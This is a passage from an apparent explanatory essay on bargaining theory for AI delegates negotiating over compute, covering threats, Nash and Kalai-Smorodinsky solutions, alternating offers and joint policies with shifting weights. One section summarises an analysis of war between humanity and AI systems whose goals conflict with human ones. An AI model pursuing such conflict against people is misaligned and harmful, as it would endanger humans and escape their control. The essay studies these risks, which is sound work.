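- Side payments: A takes the cluster and pays B the equivalent of 40 units.
- Linkage: B gives up the cluster and gets its way in some other dispute.
- Alternation: A runs the cluster for six months out of every ten, and B for the other four.
- Lotteries: A gets the cluster with probability 0.6, and B gets it otherwise.

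Payments and lotteries both have precedents. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and nobody seems to have suggested that the candidates take turns. Fearon argues that alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically. If so, the obstacle lies in domestic politics, and a modeller should represent it there, for example as a legislature that would reject a lottery.

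Powell's argument for the lottery (the simulator described earlier) applies to any costly way of settling a dispute, however complicated. It holds even for parties that love risk, because the lottery gives them the same gamble without the cost. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which both sides of a contract dispute should prefer to a lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same either way.

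The arbitration has to be binding, because if the lottery gives the cluster to B, A is left with nothing and could still expect 45 from a fight. This is why Powell classes indivisibility as a commitment problem. A side payment can fail in the same way. If A pays the 40 in advance, B can keep the money and then fight for the cluster, expecting another 25 from the fight. Instalments that stop if B attacks would help, because B would then give up most of the 40 to get 25.

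### Applications to AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the contest model to analyse a war between humanity and AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Goldstein thinks such a war is relatively likely, partly because the two sides would disagree about who would win. For instance, a benchmark score doesn't translate into a probability of victory, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Fast-growing AI capabilities would also undermine any bargain. The two sides might also lack shared landmarks, such as borders and civilians, that help human enemies keep a war limited.

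With aligned delegates, any war would be between their principals, but the difficulty of measurement still applies. The probability of 0.6 in the two-delegate case would be hard to defend if the fight depended on AI systems that nobody had seen in action. Goldstein worries that humans and machines may analyse the same evidence differently, but this is less of a concern when both sides rely on AI, especially if they use the same model.

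Goldstein also restricts the analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because a much stronger party would lose little by fighting. Under the formula, a government that was certain to win without losing anything would accept nothing less than all 100 units, and the company's only protection would be the government's goodwill.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's model to states competing to develop superintelligence, which is closer to the situation of aligned delegates. If Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, both would do better by dividing the disputed issues roughly in proportion to their strength than by fighting. If war would cost both the same and they split the surplus equally, the division is exactly 80/20. If war would cost Weakville more than Strongland, Weakville gets less than 20%. The essay still describes a significant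 risk of pre-emptive war before either state develops superintelligence, mainly because neither side could trust a deal to survive such a shift in power.

### Threats that change the fallback

A party can also change the disagreement point. Suppose A can fight more destructively, which would leave the government 5 units worse off and the company 15 units worse off. If A commits to doing so whenever there is no deal, the fallbacks become 45 − 5 = 40 for the government and 25 − 15 = 10 for the company. The surplus grows to 50. Each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus, so the deal moves from 60/40 to 65/35, and A never has to carry out the threat.

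Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations like this one. Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. The parties then bargain, and their disagreement point is the result of carrying out those threats. Game theorists call these variable threats, as opposed to fixed threats, which the situation determines.

The company can make threats as well. Say that B can also fight more destructively, at an extra cost of 5 to the company and 10 to the government:

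| | B fights normally | B fights destructively |
|---|---|---|
| A fights normally | fallback 45, 25; deal 60, 40 | fallback 35, 20; deal 57.5, 42.5 |
| A fights destructively | fallback 40, 10; deal 65, 35 | fallback 30, 5; deal 62.5, 37.5 |

Each side gets a better deal by threatening destruction, whatever the other does. If both make threats and still reach a deal, the government is only 2.5 units better off than it would be without any threats, but the total loss from a failed negotiation rises from 30 to 65. If the talks break down more than one time in seven, the government is worse off on average than if neither side could make threats. The company is worse off however often the talks break down.

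A threat improves a party's terms only if it lowers the other side's fallback by more than the party's own. If A's extra 5 had cost the company only 5 more, the deal would have stayed at 60/40. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, include this in a measure of what a player's position is worth. The measure rises with the player's ability to inflict losses on others, but it also accounts for what "spoilers" lose by their own actions.

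Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give a formula for two parties who can pay each other. Each party starts with half of the highest total they can reach together. The stronger party then gains, and the weaker loses, half of the lead that the stronger could secure in an imaginary game where each side tries only to maximize its lead over the other. In the table, the best total is 100 and the lead is 30 − 5 = 25, so A gets 50 + 12.5 = 62.5. When both parties also know all the payoffs, the main theories of variable threats (by Nash, Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten and others) all give this answer, so a modeller doesn't have to choose between them. Kalai and Kalai offer the formula mainly as guidance for an arbitrator, and don't claim that it describes how people bargain.

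All of this requires that the parties believe the threats. A loyal delegate that nothing binds will drop a threat once the talks have failed, just as it would drop the instruction to hold out for 55, because a normal fight is worth 5 more to the government. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) treats this as the basic problem with making threats, which are implausible because carrying them out hurts the party that made them. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds the problem much less serious when the same two parties interact indefinitely and can sign contracts. A threat may therefore deserve more weight between two governments that deal with each other every year than in a one-off sale.

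### Whether a fallback reached by threats should count

If threats improve the terms, delegates have a reason to look for nastier ones. *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls it a terrible idea to automatically adopt a solution that rewards threats. Vanessa Kosoy replies in a comment that there may be no real problem, because people recoil from these threats out of empathy and morality, and empathy is already part of the utility function. If the government cared about the company's losses, for example, the destructive fight would be worth less than 40 to it. But two principals who are indifferent to each other would still have 65 units at risk instead of 30. A follow-up post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, looks for alternatives to solutions in which each side maximises its own utility minus its opponent's.

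Another option is to use a baseline without threats, such as what each party has a right to. This works if the parties agree on who owns what, but that may be what they are disputing.

The baseline could also be what each party would have had if the other did not exist. Suppose that the government could build 20 units of capacity alone, the company could build 50, and together they could build 100. The surplus is then 30, and splitting it equally gives the government 35 units and the company 65. This method fails if the capacity already exists, as in the two-delegate case. Each party would have all 100 units without the other, so the baselines add up to 200, which is more than there is to divide.

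A third approach counts only acceptable conduct, meaning what a party would do even if doing so could not influence the deal. The government might fight for the capacity anyway, so the ordinary fight counts. The destructive version doesn't count, because the government would never spend 5 just to hurt the company. The deal therefore returns to 60/40. In practice, A could claim that the destructive measures also improve its chances of winning, and B might find this hard to disprove.

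*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) replaces the fallback with a coin toss. If the parties fail to agree, the winner of the toss chooses the outcome but may not hurt the other party needlessly. In the two-delegate case, the winner would take everything, so each side would get 50 on average. The government's military or legal strength no longer matters, which gives the company a reason to like this rule and the government a reason to refuse it.

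Somebody has to enforce a baseline against the party that would gain from threats. A court can refuse to uphold a contract signed under duress, and a marketplace can expel a delegate that makes threats, so a model of bargaining under either one can reasonably leave out threats. Two governments have no such authority above them. If A has really bound itself to the destructive fight, B can expect only 10 without a deal, however unfair that may be, so a loyal B accepts 35.

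B's best defence is to announce beforehand that it will refuse anything below 40, the share it would get without threats. If A believes this, it gains nothing by threatening. But B's refusal is then a commitment too, and if B refused an offer of 35, the company would lose 25 units. If A has already bound itself before it learns of B's refusal, they fight, and the principals get 40 and 10.

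## Predicting the terms: bargaining solutions and the exchange of offers

The calculations so far have assumed that the parties share the surplus equally. In 1950, Nash described two ways to test this assumption. One is to list properties (axioms) that the result should have and work out which division has all of them. The other is to model the negotiation as a game with specific moves, such as offers and replies, and find its equilibrium.

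The axiomatic approach requires only the set of possible deals and the disagreement point, while a game model also requires the rules of the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, treat the two approaches as complementary. Few real negotiations follow the exact rules of any game, but it is hard to tell which axioms suit a negotiation without some procedure in mind. The paper uses both approaches to predict what rational bargainers will do, and leaves aside which agreements would be just.

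### The Nash solution

The Nash solution is the deal with the highest product of gains, where a gain is what a party gets above its fallback. In the two-delegate case, the gains add up to 30. If A gains 10 and B gains 20, the product is 200. The product reaches its maximum of 225 when both gain 15, so the Nash solution is 60/40.

The product follows from four axioms:

- Efficiency: no other possible deal is better for both parties.
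- Symmetry: if swapping the parties would leave the problem unchanged, they get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become impossible but the chosen one is still possible, the parties still choose it.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proved that only one solution satisfies all four conditions. He set both fallbacks to zero and rescaled the utilities so that the deal with the highest product of utilities is (1, 1). No deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line where the utilities add up to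 2. If every point in the square were possible, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). The real set of deals is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence the choice stays the same.

Of Nash's axioms, critics usually attack independence. Nash defends it by arguing that two rational parties who would choose a certain deal from a wide range should be willing to agree beforehand to consider only a narrower range that includes it.

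Symmetry expresses the assumption that the parties are equally good at bargaining. This is doubtful when the delegates differ in quality, as did the two Claude models that sold the same bicycle at different prices. A modeller can instead give the parties different weights. If A's weight entitles it to two-thirds of the surplus, for example, the deal is 65/35. But the weights need independent evidence, because a model with freely chosen weights can fit any deal that gives A between 45 and 75.

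### Two alternatives to the Nash solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's axioms and got a different solution. Each party's gain is proportional to the most it could gain if the other got only its fallback. In the two-delegate case, A and B could each gain up to 30 (A would get 75 instead of 45, and B 55 instead of 25). They therefore gain equally, and the result is again 60/40.

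The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal gains, which also leads to 60/40. It is one of the proportional solutions from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). Each of these solutions keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, such as 1:1 or 2:1, whatever deals are possible.

The three solutions come apart when some deals are impossible. Suppose a law forbids A to sign away more than 40 units. B's maximum gain falls from 30 to 15, while A's is still 30. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives A twice B's gain, 20 against 10, so the deal is 65/35. The Nash and egalitarian solutions are still 60/40, because the law does not forbid that deal. The table shows what happens under other limits:

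| Most that A may sign away | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 45 units | 60, 40 | 63, 37 | 60, 40 |
| 40 units | 60, 40 | 65, 35 | 60, 40 |
| 30 units | 70, 30 | 70.7, 29.3 | 50, 30 (20 idle) |

A limit of 45 units rules out the same deals as the legislature's veto of anything below 55 for the government. The earlier calculation moved the deal to 65/35 because it treated that minimum as the government's fallback. If the veto only removes deals from the list, the Nash solution gives the government no advantage, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 3 extra units instead of the earlier 5.

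The bottom right cell shows a weakness of the egalitarian solution. B can gain at most 5, so the solution limits A to 5 as well and leaves 20 units unused. The solution is efficient only in the weak sense that no other deal is better for both parties. In practice the parties would presumably give A the unused units, but then their gains would no longer be equal.

### The axiom that each solution gives up

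The axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky put in place of independence is monotonicity. Suppose new deals become possible, so that B can now get at least as much as before alongside any given payoff to A, while A's best attainable payoff stays the same. Monotonicity requires that B not end up worse off. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, sets out how the axioms conflict. All three solutions satisfy symmetry and weak efficiency, but they differ on the rest:

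| | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes |
| Egalitarian | no | yes | yes |

To see how the Nash solution violates monotonicity, keep the limit of 40 units and suppose the government has no use for more than 75. The delegates then discover that the company can run its own jobs at night on any units the government gets beyond 60. Each of these units is worth two-thirds of a unit to the company. If the government takes 75, the company has 25 units of its own plus night use worth another 10.

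This discovery only adds to what the company could get, yet the company loses 5 under the Nash solution. That solution moves from 60/40 to 75/35 because the product of gains is now 30 × 10 = 300 at 75/35, compared with 15 × 15 = 225 at 60/40. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from 65/35 to 69/37, so both sides benefit.

Whether this counts against the Nash solution depends on what the solution is used for. A company would have good reason to object if an arbitrator used a rule that left it worse off for finding a new opportunity. The result is less strange as a prediction, because the government now has much more to gain from each unit the company gives up.

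As a compromise, Rachmilevitch suggests requiring that each party get at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs. With the 40-unit limit, this allows A any share from 60 to 65. A modeller with no strong reason to prefer either axiom could report that range instead of a single number.

### Which solutions need comparable utilities

Equal gains are meaningful only if A's and B's units of utility are comparable. If A counts each unit of capacity as 2, the egalitarian solution moves to 55/45, where A's gain of 10 units counts as 20 and matches B's gain. If A counts each unit as one half, the solution is 65/35. A delegate that can choose its own scale therefore has a reason to understate how much its principal values the capacity.

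The Nash solution avoids this problem because doubling A's utilities doubles every product, so the same deal still has the largest product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids it by comparing each party's gain only with that party's own maximum gain.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) retells an example from Kalai that shows how the Nash and egalitarian solutions differ. Two people divide 100 chips, and get nothing if they disagree. If each chip is worth $1 to both people, both solutions split the chips 50/50. If each chip is instead worth $3 to the first person, the Nash solution is still 50/50, so they get $150 and $50. The egalitarian solution gives the first person 25 chips and the second 75, so each gets $75.

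Comparisons are easiest when both principals can pay in money and each values every extra dollar about as much as the last over the relevant range. Nash pointed out that his solution then gives both the same money profit. The other two solutions give the same result as long as nothing restricts the payments.

If one principal dislikes risk, the solutions differ even without a legal limit. Suppose neither side can run the capacity alone, so both get nothing without a deal. If the company's utility is the square root of its units, its share falls from 50 units to about 33 under the Nash solution and about 38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The company does worse because it would accept a smaller certain share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. The egalitarian solution gives the company about 90 units, but only because the square roots are small numbers. Multiplying all of the company's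 utilities by 10 reduces its egalitarian share to about 38 units.

### Alternating offers

The best-known game of offers comes from a 1982 article by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A proposes a division. B either accepts it, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counteroffer in the next round. A then responds in the same way, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Neither party gets anything until they agree. To each party, a share that arrives one round later is worth only *δ* times as much, where *δ* (the discount factor) is between 0 and 1.

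Suppose at first that both parties are equally patient and that neither has anywhere else to go. The equilibrium follows in four steps:

1. Let *x* be the share that a party gets when it is its turn to propose.
2. If the other party refuses, it will propose in the next round and get *x*, which is worth *δx* now. It therefore accepts any offer above *δx* and refuses anything less.
3. The proposer offers exactly *δx* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 100 − *δx*.
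4. Therefore *x* = 100/(1 + *δ*).

If *δ* is 0.9, A proposes 52.6 for itself and 47.4 for B, and B accepts at once. If *δ* is 0.99, the split is 50.3 to 49.7. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 50/50.

Step 1 assumes that a proposer always gets the same share. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that this is true in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let *M* be the most that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium, and *m* the least. A responder never has to settle for less than *δm*, so *M* ≤ 100 − *δm*. A responder always accepts more than *δM*, so *m* ≥ 100 − *δM*. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives *M* − *m* ≤ *δ*(*M* − *m*). Since *δ* is less than 1, *M* and *m* must be equal.

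Subgame perfection is essential here because A can say that 70 is its final demand, but B knows that A would do better to accept 48 now than to wait for about 50 in the next round.

The more patient party gets the larger share. When the rounds are very short, A's share is *r*<sub>B</sub>/(*r*<sub>A</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub>), where *r* is the rate at which a party's share loses value over time. If the company loses 10% a year by waiting and the government loses 5%, the government gets two-thirds.

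### The same fallbacks under different rules

The game above ignores the 45 and the 25. How they affect the terms depends on what could lead to the fight.

Suppose first that the parties don't mind waiting, but that after every refusal there is a probability *p* that the talks collapse and the fight begins. A subordinate might start the sabotage without orders, for example. The responder then compares the offer with a gamble between the fight and its own next proposal. The steps are the same as before, with 1 − *p* in place of *δ*, except that the parties divide only the surplus of 30. The proposer gets 30/(2 − *p*) of that surplus. If *p* is 0.1 and A goes first, the deal is 60.8 to 39.2. As *p* approaches zero, the deal approaches 60 to 40.

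The limit is the Nash solution because the two proposals always have the same product of gains. Under A's proposal, A gains *a* and B gains *b*; under B's proposal, they gain *a*′ and *b*′. Each responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so *a*′ = (1 − *p*)*a* and *b* = (1 − *p*)*b*′, and therefore *ab* = *a*′*b*′. As *p* shrinks, the proposals move towards each other, and they can meet only at the point with the highest product.

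Rasmusen, an economist who studied a related model, gives the intuition that the party with the bigger share loses more if the talks collapse, so it has less reason to be tough.

Now suppose that the talks never collapse by accident. Both parties are equally impatient, and either may leave and start the fight after refusing an offer. The 45 and the 25 are now outside options. B has no reason to believe a threat by A to fight unless it gets 60, because A would get only 45 by fighting and can expect about 50 if it keeps talking. B's option is even weaker. The parties therefore split 50/50, as they would if neither option existed.

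A better option would change the terms. If A could get 55 by leaving, B would offer 55 and keep 45. In the version where talks can collapse by accident, a fallback of 55 would get A 65, because the parties would split the remaining surplus of 20 equally.

The government therefore gets 60 or 50 with the same forces, costs and odds. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that both games lead to the Nash solution when the pressure to settle is very small, if the modeller chooses the right disagreement point. If the parties settle because they fear a collapse, the disagreement point is what they would get after the collapse. If they settle because delay hurts them, it is what they get during the delay, which is nothing in this example. In a strike, it would be what the firm and the workers live on while the strike lasts.

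If both pressures are present, the answer lies in between. Let *λ* be the yearly rate of accidental collapse, and *r* the yearly rate at which both parties discount the future. With very short rounds, a formula in the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues gives A this share:

50 + 10 × *λ*/(*λ* + *r*)

If the two rates are equal, the deal is 55/45. If collapse is nine times as important as impatience, it is 59/41.

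The outside-option result depends on when a party can leave. In the version above, a party leaves only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. If a party can also leave as soon as its own offer is refused, it can credibly present that offer as final in some equilibria but not in others, so the model no longer gives a single prediction. Shaked was thinking of fast telephone markets, but a platform for AI delegates could also let parties leave at that point. According to the survey, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a somewhat different model and reached very different conclusions about outside options.

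### Patience when offers take milliseconds

If two delegates exchange an offer every millisecond and their principals discount the future at 5% a year, one more round reduces the value of each principal's share by less than two trillionths. The formula still gives the more patient party a larger share, because the split depends only on the ratio of the two discount rates. A loyal delegate is as patient as its principal, so its patience depends on how much the government or the company would lose if the capacity arrived later, not on whether software gets tired.

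But with costs this small, other details of the talks can matter more than patience:

- Smallest units. If the parties can divide the 100 units only into whole units and *δ* is above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium. Refusing an offer then costs less than one unit, so a party may hold out for even the smallest improvement. The 1989 survey doesn't regard this as a serious problem, on the grounds that bargainers usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than they distinguish discount factors. For delegates that trade offers in milliseconds, the opposite seems more likely.
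- A limit on messages. Suppose the platform allows 20 offers and the fight follows if the parties refuse them all. If A makes the first offer, B makes the last one and can give A just 45. Since waiting costs almost nothing, B refuses anything worse than 55 until then, and the deal is 45/55. With 21 offers, it is 75/25.
- Fees. If each round costs a party a fixed amount, such as the price of running the model, even a tiny difference can decide everything. In the game without outside options, if a round costs A 0.01 units and B 0.02, A gets all 100 when it goes first. If the costs are the other way round, A gets 0.01. If they are equal, there are many equilibria, some with long delays.
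- Speed. Suppose that both principals are equally patient, but B needs twice as long as A to prepare a counteroffer. Refusing then costs B twice as much, and the equations for alternating offers give A two-thirds of the capacity.

It is hard to believe that the company would give up 17 units because its delegate is a millisecond slower. The model produces this result because it includes no other loss from delay. A modeller should therefore look for the largest loss that delay really causes. If the principals approve offers at a weekly meeting, a round lasts a week, however fast the delegates are. If each exchange carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal error, that risk matters far more than a millisecond's delay, so the version with accidental collapse applies and the prediction is 60/40.

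### When backing down is costly

Alternating-offers models omit the penalty a party may face for retreating from a public demand, such as losing face or an election. Dutta's model centres on this penalty. In each round, both parties name a demand at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the parties have a deal. If not, each party decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. A party that backs down suffers a penalty of *k* for every unit by which the two demands overlapped. If both stick to their demands, they try again in the next round.

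Dutta considers parties that know each other well enough never to plan a course of action that both know to be worse than another they would follow in the same situation. Such parties agree immediately. If they are equally patient, each party's utility equals the number of units it receives, and failure to agree brings them nothing, the ratio of B's share to A's must lie between *k*<sub>B</sub>/(1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>) and (1 + *k*<sub>B</sub>)/*k*<sub>A</sub>. When both costs equal 1, A can get anything from 33 to 67 units out of 100. When both equal 10, the range narrows to between 47.6 and 52.4, and it shrinks toward a single point as the costs rise further.

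That point is one of Kalai's proportional solutions. The ratio of the two parties' costs of backing down, together with their patience, determines the proportion. If backing down is twice as costly for A as for B, A gets two-thirds of the surplus. In the two-delegate case, where the surplus is 30, A gets 20 and B gets 10, so the deal is 65/35. Neither party incurs the cost, because neither has to back down.

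This partly answers the question of where a common scale could come from. In Dutta's model, the costs depend on how many units a party concedes, not on how much it values them, so they work like an exchange rate between the parties. Nash got a different result by adding uncertainty to the game in which each party names a share. If neither party knows exactly how much there is to divide, and the chance that their demands are compatible falls smoothly as the demands rise, an extra unit adds the same risk whoever asks for it. Each party keeps asking for more until the risk to its existing gain outweighs the extra unit. In the two-delegate case, both reach this point only when their gains are equal. In general, the game leads to the Nash solution as the uncertainty shrinks.

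For AI delegates, the crucial question is whether anyone is penalized for backing down. Dutta's examples include politicians whose voters punish them for retreating and a union official who might be fired for conceding. With an AI delegate, the penalty has to fall on the principal or be part of the delegate's objective. A government that publicly announces its demand may face such a penalty, but a company whose delegate makes a private demand on a marketplace probably doesn't.

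### When to use each approach

If the modeller doesn't know how the talks will proceed, an axiomatic solution is the practical choice. It also suits a platform or an arbitrator that wants a rule for dividing the surplus. The Nash solution has the best support as a prediction, since it emerges from several different games. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has less. A game by Hervé Moulin does lead to it, but in that game the parties bid for the right to make the first proposal, and the survey by Binmore and colleagues questions whether this counts as bargaining in the usual sense. The egalitarian solution requires a common scale, such as money, or something like Dutta's costs to provide one. (Even if both delegates use a respectable solution, their demands may clash if they use different ones.)

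When the protocol is known, for example because a marketplace enforces it, a game of offers is better, since it shows the effect of deadlines, fees and exits. But it is easy to choose the wrong game. Several signs should make a modeller suspicious:

- Doubling one party's utilities changes the predicted deal, although the parties have no common scale.
- The terms improve when A's outside option rises from 40 to 45, although A would never use either.
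- The share of the party that speaks first is much larger than the other's. Such an advantage is plausible only if a refusal leads to a long or dangerous delay.
- The predicted deal swings from one extreme to the other when a trivial cost changes slightly.
- The game has many equilibria, and the modeller has picked one without giving a reason.

There can be several equilibria even with alternating offers and infinitely divisible capacity. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that this can happen when the parties' payoffs during the talks depend on how they treat each other. Two governments that keep up sanctions or sabotage while their delegates negotiate are in this position. Each can reward or punish the other's offers by changing what it does during the talks, so the figures of 45 and 25 and the order of the offers are not enough to predict the deal.

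## One joint policy for principals with different values and beliefs

So far the delegates have divided something between their principals. They could instead agree on a single AI system that serves both, and bargain over its policy, the rule that determines what it does given whatever it has observed. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the examples of a couple buying a household robot and two nations considering deploying one extremely powerful AI system together. If the nations can't agree on a policy, they may race to build separate systems, which leaves less time to make either one safe.

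In the two-delegate case, suppose the government and the company could run the 100 units as one cluster under a joint system. Its policy has to cover how closely inspectors may examine the jobs on the cluster and whose jobs run first when it is busy. A principal that got its way on both issues would be as well off as if it owned the whole cluster, so its utility would be 100. If the talks fail, the two sides fight and expect utilities of 45 and 25, as before.

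### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that narrows down the policies worth considering. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a version for systems that make a series of decisions. If the principals share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

*w*<sub>A</sub> × *U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub> × *U*<sub>B</sub>

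where *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> are the principals' utilities, and the weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> stay fixed. The premises are:

- Each principal judges a policy by the utility it can expect from it.
- Both principals assign the same probabilities to the consequences of every policy.
- They can use a lottery to choose between policies before the system starts.

We can see why the theorem holds by plotting each policy as a point, with the government's expected utility on one axis and the company's on the other. Because lotteries are possible, every point on a straight line between two possible points is also possible, so the region of possible points is convex. At any point on its outer edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives the weights, and no possible policy has a higher weighted sum than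 the policy at that point. This is true even if the principals have different beliefs, but they need shared beliefs for the system to keep using the same weights as it learns.

The weights set the rate at which the system trades one principal's utility for another's. If the government's weight is twice the company's, the system will take one unit of utility from the government only if this gives the company more than two. The weights don't measure how much each principal matters morally, because they also depend on the arbitrary scales of the utilities.

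The theorem holds for any weights, so the delegates still have to bargain over them, perhaps using a bargaining solution. Critch points out that a policy that gives one nation all the weight is Pareto-optimal, but the other nation would never agree to it.

Sometimes no choice of weights picks out a split that both principals would accept. If the system only divides 100 units between them, equal weights make every split equally good, because the total is always 100. With any other weights, the principal with the larger weight gets everything, and the other would rather fight. The contract then has to specify the split itself.

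### Trading issues and betting on events

Suppose the government gives 80% of the weight to inspections and 20% to the schedule, while the company does the opposite. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50% of what it wants. If the government decides about inspections and the company decides about the schedule, each gets 80%.

A system with equal weights would choose this trade, because letting the government decide about inspections adds 80 to the sum, while letting the company decide adds only 20. The trade remains best as long as neither weight is more than four times the other, so the delegates don't need to agree on exact weights. The Nash solution also gives each side 80, even though the government has the better fallback. If the government gained any more on the schedule, the company would lose four times as much.

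Legislators routinely make such trades. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of an independent senator with the deciding vote who supports several government bills in return for the one policy they care about most.

Suppose the principals disagree about a fact instead. Both simply want units of capacity, but the government thinks a new power station is 80% likely to open on time, and the company thinks 20%. They agree that the system will give all 100 units to the government if the station opens on time, and to the company if it doesn't. Each expects 0.8 × 100 = 80 units.

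| | Trading issues | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| The principals differ in | values | beliefs |
| Each gets by meeting halfway | 50 | 50 |
| Each expects from the deal | 80 | 80 |
| They actually get | 80, 80 | 100, 0 or 0, 100 |
| Total | 160 | 100 |

The principals expect as much from the bet as from the trade, but only the trade can give both of them what they expect. They can't both be right about the power station, and the bet always pays out 100 units in total. Whatever single probability someone assigns to the event, they will expect the two shares to add up to 100. A modeller who adds up the principals' own expectations will therefore overstate the bet's total payout by 60 units.

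### Weights that follow the evidence

Fixed weights can prevent a bet that both principals want. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from nothing. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from half.

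No fixed weights give both Alice and Bob an expected 27. If the robot gives Alice weight *r* and Bob weight 1 − *r*, giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). The robot therefore always gives the cake to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, always halves it if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and always gives it to Alice if *r* is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, but even if the robot uses the colour to break the tie, one of them can expect at most 20.

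Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a system without this limitation. They prove that when beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal policy has to do two things. It must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. It must also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal gave in advance to what the system has since observed:

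new weights of A and B = *w*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>A</sub>(observations) : *w*<sub>B</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>(observations)

The probabilities are conditional on the system's own actions. In the power station example, the weights start equal. If the station opens on time, the ratio of the government's weight to the company's becomes 0.8 to 0.2, or 4:1, so the government gets all 100 units. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1:4 and the company gets them. If the government and the company disagree equally strongly about a second, unrelated event and the government is right both times, the ratio rises to 16:1. If each is right once, it returns to 1:1.

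A mild disagreement may not lead to a bet. When the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9, so giving her all of it scores 27 and halving it scores 20. If she were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, her weight would rise to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would then score 18, so the robot would halve it.

The proof uses an imaginary coin toss, weighted by *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>, whose result is hidden from the system. If the coin lands on A's side, the world works as A's principal believes, and only that principal's utility counts. Otherwise, the same is true for B's principal. The best policy for this imaginary problem is Pareto-optimal for the real one. As the system observes more, it updates the probability that the coin landed on each side, and these probabilities are the shifting weights.

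If both principals want the same things, the shift in weights is ordinary learning, and both benefit when the system relies on the better forecaster. But if they want different things, a principal who forecasts badly loses influence over the system's goals as well as its beliefs.

### Whether the loser will honour the bet

Desai and colleagues tested a system of this kind in a simple game where it moves across a grid. The first principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time.

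When every move worked, the system first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second principal had given eight straight successes a probability of 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17%, so the first principal's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In another run, moves could fail, and the first one did. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero. A delegate should therefore avoid claiming certainty about anything the system might observe.

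Desai and colleagues also used simulations to estimate what the losing principal expected at each step. The second principal remained optimistic until the system turned away from goal 2, while the first had no hope after the failed move. Neither principal could leave the arrangement, so the experiment only indicates when a loser would be tempted to leave.

In the two-delegate case, whichever side loses the bet has a strong incentive to fight. If the power station opens on time, the company gets nothing under the bet but could expect 25 from a fight. Its delegate is loyal to the company, so it fights. If the station is late, the government is in the same position, with 45 to gain from a fight.

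Even if nothing can bind the loser to the contract, the principals can still make a smaller bet. Suppose the outcome of the fight doesn't depend on whether the power station opens on time. The contract could give the government 75 and the company 25 if the station opens on time, and the government 45 and the company 55 if it doesn't. The loser then never gets less than it would from fighting. The government expects 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69, and the company expects 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 25 = 49. Each expects 9 more than it would get from the 60/40 split.

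### Whether the bet deserves respect

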